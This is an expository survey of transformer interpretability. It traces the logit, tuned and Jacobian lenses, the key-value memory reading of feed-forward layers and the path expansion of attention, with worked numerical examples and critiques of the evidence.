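The lens can be misleading even when a layer only adds a constant. Suppose the last layer of the two-dimensional transformer adds (0, 4) on every input. A stream of (2, −1) before that layer gives logits of 1 for "mat", 5 for "dog" and −1 for "ran", so the lens shows "dog". The final vector is (2, 3), with logits of 5, 1 and 3, so the model predicts "mat". The switch from "dog" to "mat" doesn't reflect any further processing of this input, since the last layer adds the same vector every time.

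### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the 2021 notebook

On 17 May 2021, nostalgebraist updated the post with a link to a new notebook that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL. The notebook also examined the contributions of attention and feed-forward sub-blocks separately. This split brought the method closer to claim 1, in which the two kinds of layer are separate terms of the sum, seven months before the 2021 framework. PyPI's *Large autoregressive language modeling helpers* documents a software package that runs the lens on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

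The original lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, so the notebook also introduced a variant that keeps the model's last layer, F_L:

extended lens(x_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(x_ℓ + F_L(x_ℓ)))

Belrose and colleagues found that keeping the last layer in the logit lens helped only partly. It was expected to help because the last layer may convert the stream into output directions. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, they could not interpret the predictions before layer 21.

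The logit lens failed in other ways on later models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the input token, whereas nostalgebraist had found that the input suddenly disappeared in GPT-2. That disappearance is therefore not a general property of transformers, at least as seen through this lens.

Belrose and colleagues also measured bias by averaging each layer's predictions over a large body of text and comparing that average with the average final prediction. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the averages was about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens systematically favours some words at layer 10, one can't interpret the change between layers 10 and 20 as the model updating its prediction in response to the text.

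### The tuned lens (2023)

Belrose and colleagues attributed these failures partly to representational drift, in which layers encode the same information differently. They measured drift by comparing how the entries of the stream vary together from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two entries with extremely large variation appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After they removed these two, layers were still less alike the further apart they were. In many models, the pattern of variation changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the logit lens assumes for all the others.

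The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(x_ℓ) = logit lens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and b_ℓ supplies the average update that the logit lens omits. In the example with the constant (0, 4), setting b_ℓ to (0, 4) and A_ℓ to the identity would correct the reading exactly. Training starts from the identity and minimises the KL divergence from the model's final prediction, not from the true next word. This discourages the correction from learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

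Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65.5 million tokens in total. The correction is also much smaller than a new output layer. For the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ would have 1,600 × 1,600 = 2.56 million entries, while a separate unembedding would need 80 million per layer.

The tuned lens had lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better in every case, including on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. To check whether it relied on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output and erased them from the stream. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They also repeated the ResNet test by Jastrzębski and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, updates pointed against the loss gradient at least 95% of the time, though the cosine similarity between update and gradient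 never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. This result supports gradual refinement and doesn't depend on a lens.

Changes in the tuned lens's predictions across layers could be used to detect prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But an existing method that used only the middle layer's vectors did as well or better on all but one task.

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it can learn to predict the answer from early clues, even if the model hasn't yet computed it. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee an accurate picture of the model's intermediate steps.

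### The Jacobian lens (2026)

Researchers at Anthropic addressed this problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic released the paper on 6 July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026). The paper's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also gives each layer a matrix, but calculates it from the model's derivatives instead of training it to predict the output.

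A small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final vectors at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that relates the two changes. The method averages it over positions and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(x_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ x_ℓ))

Replacing J_ℓ with the identity gives the logit lens. As in the expansion of a ResNet's gradient, the Jacobian at a single position is the identity plus a term for each path through the remaining layers, and the slopes in these terms depend on the text. The logit lens keeps only the identity, which is the path that skips all of those layers. The J-lens also includes the average effect of the other paths and the effect on later tokens through attention.

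In the two-dimensional transformer, the stream after the attention head is (2, 2). When the second entry is negative, the remaining neuron is off and J is the identity. When the neuron is on, J turns (2, 2) into the true final vector, (1, 3). If the neuron is on in half of all contexts, the average J gives (1.5, 2.5). The logits are then 4 for "mat", 0.5 for "dog" and 2.5 for "ran", compared with 4, 2 and 2 from the logit lens and 4, −1 and 3 from the full model. Averaging makes the reading less exact for any one text, but reflects the vector's typical effect across many texts.

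| Method | Vector it decodes | Origin of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | x_ℓ | None |
| Extended lens | x_ℓ + F_L(x_ℓ) | The model's last layer |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ | Training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ x_ℓ | Average slopes of the remaining layers |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on problems with a known intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave fragments of words in the first 58% of the network's depth, but showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward and never had "Mars" as its top token.

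Across six sets of such problems, the J-lens found the intermediate concept most reliably, and the tuned lens did worst. The J-lens beat the logit lens slightly on two sets and substantially on four. On the multi-step questions, erasing J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing directions from either other lens, so the J-lens directions seem closer to those the model computes with.

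The order reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens may do poorly partly because it has no constant term. A layer that adds (0, 4) to every input has a slope of zero, so J doesn't include it. Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor score as an advantage because they want to read intermediate steps, not the eventual output.

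None of the three lenses gave meaningful readings in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. In those layers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its term b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content that words could express or hold such content in a form that the J-lens misses.

### Current use

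The logit lens is still in use alongside its successors. Kongmanee applied it to GPT-2 in 2025 to study questions whose answer was in one of several documents. When that document was in the middle of the prompt, the model took more layers, on average, to settle on the right answer after first ranking it top. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful in later layers, where it captures much of what the J-lens does. Researchers have also applied the same projection to weights, including the value vectors of feed-forward layers.

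All these methods describe a vector as a list of single tokens, which leaves out a great deal. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of up to about 25 J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the stream's variance, although this part had a large effect on what the model could report. A lens also decodes the accumulated total without tracing which earlier components produced it, and Elhage and colleagues regard the paths that produce that total as more fundamental than the stream itself.

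Outside evidence for the J-lens is recent and mixed. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 framework. Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method has found something significant but warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact.

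*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on the model for which nostalgebraist devised the original lens. One version of the method seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all the prompts, all generic filler. The authors traced these tokens to a few entries of the residual stream with extremely large values, and they present the attempt as a set of mistakes for others to avoid. The result therefore does not settle whether the J-lens fails on small models, a question Gurnee and colleagues also leave open.

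## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories (2020)

The logit lens doesn't show which component produced a prediction. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues looked for the source in the feed-forward layers, which the 2021 paper mostly left out. They treated each neuron as a stored record, with its input weights as the key and its output vector as the value. When the vector at a position matches the key, the neuron adds the value to the stream. They also decoded the stream just before and after each feed-forward layer, which brought them close to the residual-stream view a year before the 2021 paper.

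### Two formulas

Without bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is one neuron's key, the same row of V is that neuron's value, and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A neural memory, an older design that stores information as pairs of vectors, computes

MN(x) = softmax(x·Kᵀ)·V

Both take the dot product of x with every key, convert the dot products into coefficients, and sum the values weighted by those coefficients. They differ only in the function that converts the dot products. The table gives the coefficients for a vector x and three keys, and then for 2x and the same keys.

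| Dot product of x and key | ReLU | Softmax | ReLU, x doubled | Softmax, x doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.705 | 4 | 0.879 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.259 | 2 | 0.119 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.002 |

Softmax weights always add up to one, so increasing one memory's weight reduces the weight left for the others, and the output is a weighted average of the values even when no key matches well. ReLU treats each key separately, so another matching key would not change the other keys' coefficients. If every dot product is negative, the layer adds nothing to the stream.

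For a given input, each neuron's contribution to the running sum depends only on its own key and value, so claim 1 applies to neurons as well as layers.

### From memory networks to transformers

Geva and colleagues take the memory formula from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), who described a question-answering model in *End-To-End Memory Networks*. The model reads a short story about, say, Sam dropping an apple, and answers questions such as "Where is the apple?" It turns each sentence of the story into a key mᵢ and a value cᵢ, and turns the question into a state u. Each look-up, or "hop", weights the values by how well their keys match the state, then adds the result to the state:

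o_k = Σᵢ softmax(u_k · mᵢ) cᵢ

u_{k+1} = u_k + o_k

The state is a running sum of the question's embedding and everything the model has retrieved. After the last hop, a linear map and a softmax convert this sum into probabilities for the possible answer words. This design appeared in March 2015, months before the first ResNet. The hops build on one another, and on questions that require two facts from the story, the error rate fell from 62.0% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 14.0% with three.

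In *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks*, Liu and Perez (2016) compared end-to-end memory networks to residual networks, with the retrieved vector as the residual function and the old state as the shortcut. They then replaced the plain addition of the two with highway-network gates, which raised average accuracy on 20 types of question from 94.1% to 96.3% with the larger of two training sets.

The memories in these models come from the input text, so their closest counterpart in a transformer is attention, whereas the keys and values of a feed-forward layer are learned parameters, the same for every text. In an early version of the original transformer paper, from June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues compared the feed-forward and attention formulas in an appendix titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", and identified the weights of the two feed-forward matrices as keys and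 values. They also replaced every feed-forward layer with attention over learned keys and values, keeping the number of parameters the same. On English–German translation, the standard model scored 25.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Two versions of the replacement scored 25.5 and 25.9, but took 16 hours to train instead of 12.

Later papers credit the analogy to different sources. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) credit Vaswani and colleagues, citing the appendix in the third version of *Attention Is All You Need*. Geva and colleagues credit Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), who worked out the same correspondence in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*.

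The 2019 design removes the feed-forward layers and gives each attention head a set of learned key-value pairs, called persistent vectors, alongside the keys and values it computes from the text. One softmax covers both sets, so more weight on stored information leaves less for context. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, a 114-million-parameter version matched a transformer with 209 million. Without the persistent vectors, it performed poorly. Keeping separate feed-forward layers but replacing their ReLU with softmax also worked less well than merging them with attention.

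The 2019 paper's acknowledgements thank Omer Levy, who later co-wrote the 2020 paper with Geva. The 2020 paper also cites the 2019 paper.

As Geva and colleagues point out, showing that a memory can replace a feed-forward layer does not reveal what an ordinary feed-forward layer stores. The matching formulas don't reveal it either, because they match even for a layer with random weights. Irie and colleagues give another reason not to read much into the form. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding, for each training input x_t, the product of an error signal e_t and that input. Applied to a new input x, the trained matrix therefore gives

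Wx = W₀x + Σ_t (x_t · x) e_t

where W₀ is the matrix before training. This is also a key-value memory, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values, and the formula holds for any linear layer trained in this way. Calling a layer a key-value memory therefore explains little until someone examines its keys and values.

### What activates the keys

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model with 247 million parameters. Baevski and Auli had trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 keys.

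They sampled ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they ran the training sentences through the model and computed the neuron's coefficient for every prefix. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients and gave them to one annotator, a graduate student in language processing. The annotator looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow (such as a repeated word) or semantic (such as a shared topic).

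The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to prefixes that ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 up. A key in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, such as "between 3 pm and 7". One in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, even when the prefixes shared no obvious wording.

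Geva and colleagues also tested the keys without human annotators. For each of 1,600 keys, they deleted the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 prefixes and measured how much the key's coefficient changed. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the annotators' finding that upper-layer keys depend less on the exact word at the end of the text.

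### What the values predict

To read a value, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does with the stream. The neuron's coefficient changes how sharply the resulting distribution peaks, but not the ranking of tokens. In the two-dimensional transformer, for example, the top token of the neuron's value is "ran".

Geva et al. expected each value to predict the token that tends to follow its key's pattern. For every neuron, they took the training prefix that gave the highest coefficient and compared the token that came next in the text with the token the value ranked highest. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, reaching 3.5%. A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of about 268,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

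That baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because common words may appear often both in real text and as the values' top tokens. If "the" followed 5% of the top prefixes and were the top token of 10% of the values, the two would agree on "the" 0.5% of the time even if keys and values were unrelated, which is over a thousand times the uniform rate. Pairing each value with the top prefix of another neuron in the same layer would measure this effect, but Geva and colleagues do not report this comparison.

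The test is also strict because it uses a single prefix per neuron and requires an exact match. A neuron that responds to television shows and promotes a dozen words about broadcasting would usually fail it. When Geva and colleagues looked at the next token's rank instead, they found it tended to be higher in the upper layers.

They also examined the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the value's top token followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. For the other 54, it followed none of them. The best matches are too specific to be explained by the predicted words being common. One value predicted "part", which was the next token in 92% of its key's top prefixes, including "owing in large". Another predicted "each", which was correct for 68%, including "when bees and wasps resemble". This supports a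 direct link from context to next word in some upper-layer neurons, but does not establish one for a typical neuron.

### A running prediction

A layer's top prediction usually differs from that of every individual neuron in it. On 4,000 prefixes from text the model had not trained on, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once. In every layer, the feed-forward output's top token differed from every value's top token in at least about 68% of cases. Adding values together can easily produce this result. If one value gives three tokens scores of 3, 0 and 2, and another gives them 0, 3 and 2, the totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the third token ranks first although neither value ranked it first.

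When at least one value's top prediction matched its layer's, 60% of the predictions were common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the inputs were shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store predictions for very common patterns, while most other predictions combine many neurons.

They then followed the prediction through the network. Writing r for the stream just before a feed-forward layer and y for the layer's output, they decoded r, y and the sum r + y. Decoding r is essentially the logit lens, though they do not cite nostalgebraist's post from earlier that year. They also decoded y separately, which the post did not do, so they could compare what the stream already predicted with what the layer added. This combines claim 1 with claim 4, since it treats the stream as a sum and reads one term as an effect on the vocabulary scores.

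In the bottom few layers, the stream's top token matched the model's final prediction in about a third of cases. Both this share and the probability of the predicted token grew rapidly from layer 10. Geva and colleagues conclude that the lower layers determine roughly a third of the predictions. Their measurement supports a slightly weaker claim, because it checks each layer separately. A prediction could match at layer 2, change at layer 6 and return later, and a frequent word such as "the" could match early by chance.

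To see how each feed-forward layer changed the prediction, they sorted the examples into four cases. In the table, A, B and C stand for different tokens.

| Case | Top token of r | Top token of y | Top token of r + y | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stream's prediction survives | A | B | A | Most examples |
| Both agree | A | A | A | Less common |
| Compromise | A | B | C | Most of the changes |
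| The layer overrides the stream | A | B | B | Rare |

If r and y both rank the same token first, so does their sum, so no other case is possible. A feed-forward layer therefore usually adds a vector that would predict a different token on its own but leaves the top token unchanged. When the top token changes, the new one is usually a token that neither the stream nor the layer ranked first. Geva and colleagues call this a "compromise".

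The changes could still be large in the final layer. Of 100 compromises examined there, 66 changed the token to an unrelated one ("people" to "same") and 34 to a related one ("later" to "earlier").

### The veto conjecture

Geva and colleagues suggested that the compromises might occur because a feed-forward layer acts as a "veto", lowering the score of the stream's top token so that another strong candidate replaces it.

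| | mat | dog | ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Feed-forward output | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stream after the layer | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The stream's top token is "mat" and the layer's own top token is "dog", but the top token after adding the layer's output to the stream is "ran", mainly because "ran" was a close second to "mat" in the stream and the layer lowered the score of "mat".

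In a 2022 follow-up, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues tested the opposite explanation, that candidates fall because a layer raises the scores of other tokens. They ran 2,000 examples through the same WikiText model and a 24-layer GPT-2. In each layer, they measured how the ten neurons that contributed most changed the leading token's score.

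When the leading token had its largest drop in rank, these neurons changed its score by an average of 0.1 in GPT-2 and −0.01 in the WikiText model. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, they raised its score by an average of 1.3 in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues conclude that the layers work mainly by promoting tokens. That fits the GPT-2 results, since a veto should have clearly lowered the scores of the falling tokens. In the WikiText model, for which they had proposed the veto, the average change was close to zero for rising tokens too.

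The distinction between promotion and elimination is also ambiguous, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the feed-forward output in the example were 0, 5 and 4 instead of −3, 2 and 1, the final scores would be 4, 5 and 7 and every probability would be the same, but the layer would not have lowered the score of "mat". Comparing each token's change with the average change over the vocabulary would remove this ambiguity.

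### What the top examples can show

Annotators saw only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most, so a clear pattern in them may not hold for the rest of the text that activates the neuron. If 10% to 50% of neurons are active on a typical prefix, the average neuron is active on the same share of prefixes, or 10 to 50 million in a training set of 100 million tokens.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that top examples can be misleading. One entry of BERT's final vector responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs in one set of sentences, but to accounts of historical events that began with a date in sentences from Wikipedia. Across four collections of text, each entry they studied showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

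They also ran a control that the 2020 study lacked. Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most strongly activated a single entry, and in 82% of those that scored highest along a random direction. For sentences picked at random, the figure was 14%. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's vector space, so the top examples for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Finding a pattern for all 160 keys is therefore weak evidence that each neuron detects that pattern.

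The comparison is inexact because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied entries of the final vector, not feed-forward neurons. One can rotate the stream, so its individual entries need not mean anything. A feed-forward neuron applies its nonlinear function to one direction, which gives that direction a special role. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons whose output vectors predict one token are less likely to produce the illusion, since they should promote that token in any context. The top prompts in that study came from at least two kinds of text, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing.

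The 2022 follow-up did include a random-vector control for the values. Annotators looked for concepts among the top 30 tokens for each value. In the WikiText model, 55.1% of these tokens fitted a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value had "drinks", "coffee" and "tea" among its top tokens, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". These results are better evidence than the key patterns that individual neurons store something meaningful.

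### The assumption of one embedding space

Like the logit lens, the vocabulary readings in the 2020 study rely on the assumption that all layers share one embedding space. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naïve. They suggest that the lower layers may use a different space, which would explain why the values there did not predict the next token. A single space would seem more natural to them if a model only looked up values and added them to the stream, so they suspect that the interplay between feed-forward and attention layers changes the space.

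The follow-up makes a complete mismatch less likely. In every layer of the WikiText model, 40% to 70% of the values' top tokens fitted a concept, even where agreement with the next token had been close to zero. Many lower-layer values therefore seem to use vocabulary directions without predicting the next word. They may write information for later layers to read, as in claim 2. The 2020 study could not test this because it measured only what each vector would predict if the model stopped there.

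The follow-up also weakens one part of the refinement experiment. When annotators read the output of a whole feed-forward layer instead of a single neuron's value, only 19.7% of the top tokens in the WikiText model fitted a concept, excluding common words and punctuation. Geva and colleagues concluded that the projection of the whole output is not interpretable. The "top token of y" in the four cases above is therefore often not a meaningful prediction, and a "compromise" may not involve two real alternatives.

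### Comparison with sparse autoencoders (2025)

Many researchers now look for meaningful directions with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of active features, ideally with one meaning each. A typical one computes ReLU(xW₁)W₂ plus biases, the same formula as a key-value memory. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues therefore asked, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), whether such features are easier to understand than the neurons a feed-forward layer already has.

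The table shows some of their results for layer 13 of Google's Gemma-2-2B. In the second column of results, only the ten most active neurons are kept for each token, and in the last, the feed-forward layers have random weights.

| Measure | Neurons | Top ten neurons | Autoencoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a short description predicts when a feature is active | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
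| How well a few features reveal a known property of the text | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| How far one simple concept splits across features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Share of the layer's output variance retained | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 1.000 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer only a limited advantage, and they found similar results for Llama-3.1-8B. On the first measure, however, the neurons beat the random baseline by 0.031, while the autoencoder beat it by 0.103. The reported uncertainty of about ±0.25 is larger than either margin. Keeping only the top ten neurons nearly closes the gap with the autoencoder but discards 84% of the variance in the layer's output. The neurons' perfect score for not splitting concepts also means little, because random weights scored almost as well.

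One of the researchers then judged 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features from the ten texts that activated each most strongly, without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. In the 2020 study every key had a pattern, but the two studies used different models and different standards. Geva and colleagues accepted a pattern that occurred in three of 25 prefixes, while Ye and colleagues judged each feature as a whole. By this stricter standard, the two methods had similar results partly because neither produced clear patterns for most features.

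Ye and colleagues also compared the neurons with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input using sparse features. By their measure, 41% of the neurons' values had no close counterpart in the transcoder, and 66% of the transcoder's features had none among the neurons. They could not tell whether the transcoder had separated neurons with several meanings into simpler parts or learned features that the layer doesn't use.

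Many recent models also use a more complicated neuron than the one Geva and colleagues studied. Its coefficient is a product of two terms:

mᵢ = (gᵢ · x) × Swish(kᵢ · x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and gᵢ is a second set of input weights, so each value in effect has two keys. Ye and colleagues treat the product as the memory coefficient, so the output is still a weighted sum of values. But the coefficient can now be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron subtracts its value and suppresses the tokens that the value ranks highest. An annotator who looks only at the largest positive coefficients would miss this suppression.

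Researchers continue to build on the key-value reading. *MemoryLLM* (2026) reports that in a 24-layer model, tokens with similar meanings activated similar keys at every depth, and that the last layers had more outlier keys, which contributed most of the output. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists feed-forward storage as one of two main hypotheses about where models store knowledge. It also describes a 2024 experiment in which changing a model's keys generally worked better than changing its values. Such edits test the reading more directly than top examples do, because they measure how changing a key or a value affects the model.

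## Self-attention as a sum of paths through heads (2021)

A transformer without its nonlinear feed-forward layers can be written exactly as a sum of paths through its attention heads, if its attention patterns are taken as given. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) published this expansion in *Attention is not all you need*, nine months before the Anthropic paper. Elhage and colleagues call it the "most striking example" of earlier work that contains their mathematics. Attention rollout had already summed over paths, but it averaged the heads in each layer and assumed that they copied their inputs unchanged. Dong and colleagues kept every head separate and included its value and output matrices.

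### One term for each sequence of heads

Let X be a matrix with one row for each token's vector. An attention head turns it into

P X W

The attention pattern P multiplies X on the left, so it mixes rows and moves information between tokens. W, the product of the head's value and output matrices, multiplies X on the right, so it transforms every token's vector in the same way. Attention layers are usually described as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results.

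Take two layers without residual connections, with heads a and b in the first and c and d in the second. The first layer gives P_a X W_a + P_b X W_b. Feeding this into the second layer and multiplying out gives

P_c P_a X W_a W_c + P_c P_b X W_b W_c + P_d P_a X W_a W_d + P_d P_b X W_b W_d

Each term follows one sequence of heads, with the patterns collecting on the left and the weights on the right. For L layers, the general term is

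(P_L … P_2 P_1) X (W_1 W_2 … W_L)

with one head chosen from each layer. To include residual connections, Dong and colleagues add a "head 0" to every layer, whose P and W are both the identity matrix. A path that skips a layer goes through head 0 there. Biases hardly complicate the sum. Every row of an attention pattern adds up to one, so mixing tokens leaves a bias that they all share unchanged, and all the biases together contribute a single vector to every token.

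This is claim 3 for attention-only networks. The notation also contains the algebra of claim 5, because Dong and colleagues merge the query and key matrices into one matrix and the value and output matrices into another. Kobayashi and colleagues had merged only the value and output matrices.

### Counting the paths

With H heads per layer, a path has H + 1 options at each layer, so there are (H + 1)^L paths. The theorem in the paper gives the total as H^L, which is correct only without residual connections. The number of paths that go through exactly k heads is "L choose k" × H^k. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of BERT-base, the counts are:

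| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | almost none |
| 1 | 144 | almost none |
| 2 | 9,504 | almost none |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10¹² | 17.5% |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38.3% |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38.3% |
| Any number | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 100% |

At each layer, a path can go through any one of twelve heads or skip the layer, so the average path goes through a head in 11.1 of the 12 layers. Only about one path in 60 million goes through three heads or fewer. In the ResNets that Veit and colleagues studied, the average path went through half the blocks, because each block gave a path only two options, going through it or skipping it.

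In an appendix, Dong and colleagues plot these distributions for GPT-3, BERT and several other models, and suggest that models dominated by long paths are less efficient. They point out that GPT-3 is the most extreme case and that other researchers had matched its performance with far smaller models. This is weak evidence, because the distribution depends only on the numbers of layers and heads and would be the same for a model with random weights.

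### Patterns that depend on other paths

Fixing the attention patterns makes each layer a linear function of X. But the network computes those patterns from X, and a pattern in layer 2 depends on what layer 1 added to the stream.

Suppose two tokens have the single-number vectors 0 and 2, and each of two layers has one head, with W equal to 1, and a residual connection. The first token attends only to itself, so it stays at 0. At the second token, the first head divides its weight equally between the two tokens and adds 1, making the vector 3. The second head gives ¾ of its weight to the second token and adds 2.25. The result is 5.25, which is also the sum of the four paths.

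| Path | Contribution at the second token |
|---|---|
| Through neither head | 2 |
| Through the first head only | 1 |
| Through the second head only | 1.5 |
| Through both heads | 0.75 |
| Sum | 5.25 |

Deleting the first head can also change the path that goes only through the second. Suppose the second head's attention scores are proportional to the product of the two tokens' vectors. Without the first head, the second token reaches the second head as 2 instead of 3, so the head's weight on it falls from ¾ to about 0.62. The path through the second head alone shrinks from 1.5 to 1.24, and the result is 3.24 instead of the 3.5 we would get by removing only the two paths through the first head.

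Dong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by calling the paths "weakly-interdependent", since the attention patterns depend jointly on the input while the weight matrices on each path do not. They don't measure how weak the dependence is, and it could be strong in a model whose early heads mainly determine which positions later heads attend to.

### Collapse to a single vector

Dong and colleagues used the decomposition to show that when attention layers are stacked with nothing else, all the tokens quickly become identical, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, so a token matrix whose rows are all the same has rank 1 (unless they are all zero).

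To measure how far X is from this state, they subtract from every row the one vector x that best approximates them all:

res(X) = X − 1xᵀ

Here 1 is a column of ones, so 1xᵀ repeats x in every row. The paper calls the difference the "residual", a use of the word unrelated to residual connections. The size of this difference, S, measures the spread of the tokens. S is the square root of the product of the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute values in res(X).

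For a network of L attention layers without residual connections or MLPs, the theorem is

S_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · S₀^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d

S₀ is the spread of the input, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and β is an upper limit on the size of any head's weights. Applying a simpler bound, S_new ≤ c · S³, once per layer gives this one. If c is ½ and S₀ is 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.0625 after two, 0.00012 after three and 9 × 10⁻¹³ after four. By comparison, halving the spread at every layer would leave 0.0625 after four. The decay is "doubly exponential" because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

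For several heads, Dong and colleagues give c < 1 as the condition for guaranteed convergence. The bound also depends on the spread of the input, S₀, and shrinks only if c · S₀² is below 1. With c = ½ and S₀ = 2, the bound grows to 4 and then to 32.

The cube comes from the way a head computes its pattern:

1. Write X as the shared part 1xᵀ plus the differences R = res(X), and substitute this into the attention scores.
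2. Discard every term that adds the same amount to all the scores in a row, since softmax ignores such shifts.
3. Two terms remain. One is the same in every row, so on its own it would give all tokens the same attention pattern and make them identical after a single layer.
4. The other has the form R W_QK Rᵀ/√d, where W_QK is the merged query–key matrix. It contains R twice, once from the queries and once from the keys.
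5. When the head applies the pattern to the tokens, R enters a third time, so any difference that survives is proportional to R³.

Similar tokens therefore produce similar patterns, which make the tokens even more similar. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, contrasted this with classical results in which products of independent stochastic matrices (non-negative matrices whose rows sum to one) converge only exponentially. They proved the same cubic rate for attention whose rows and columns both sum to one, if the attention scores are close to zero. In their trained models, however, this attention collapsed considerably later than ordinary attention.

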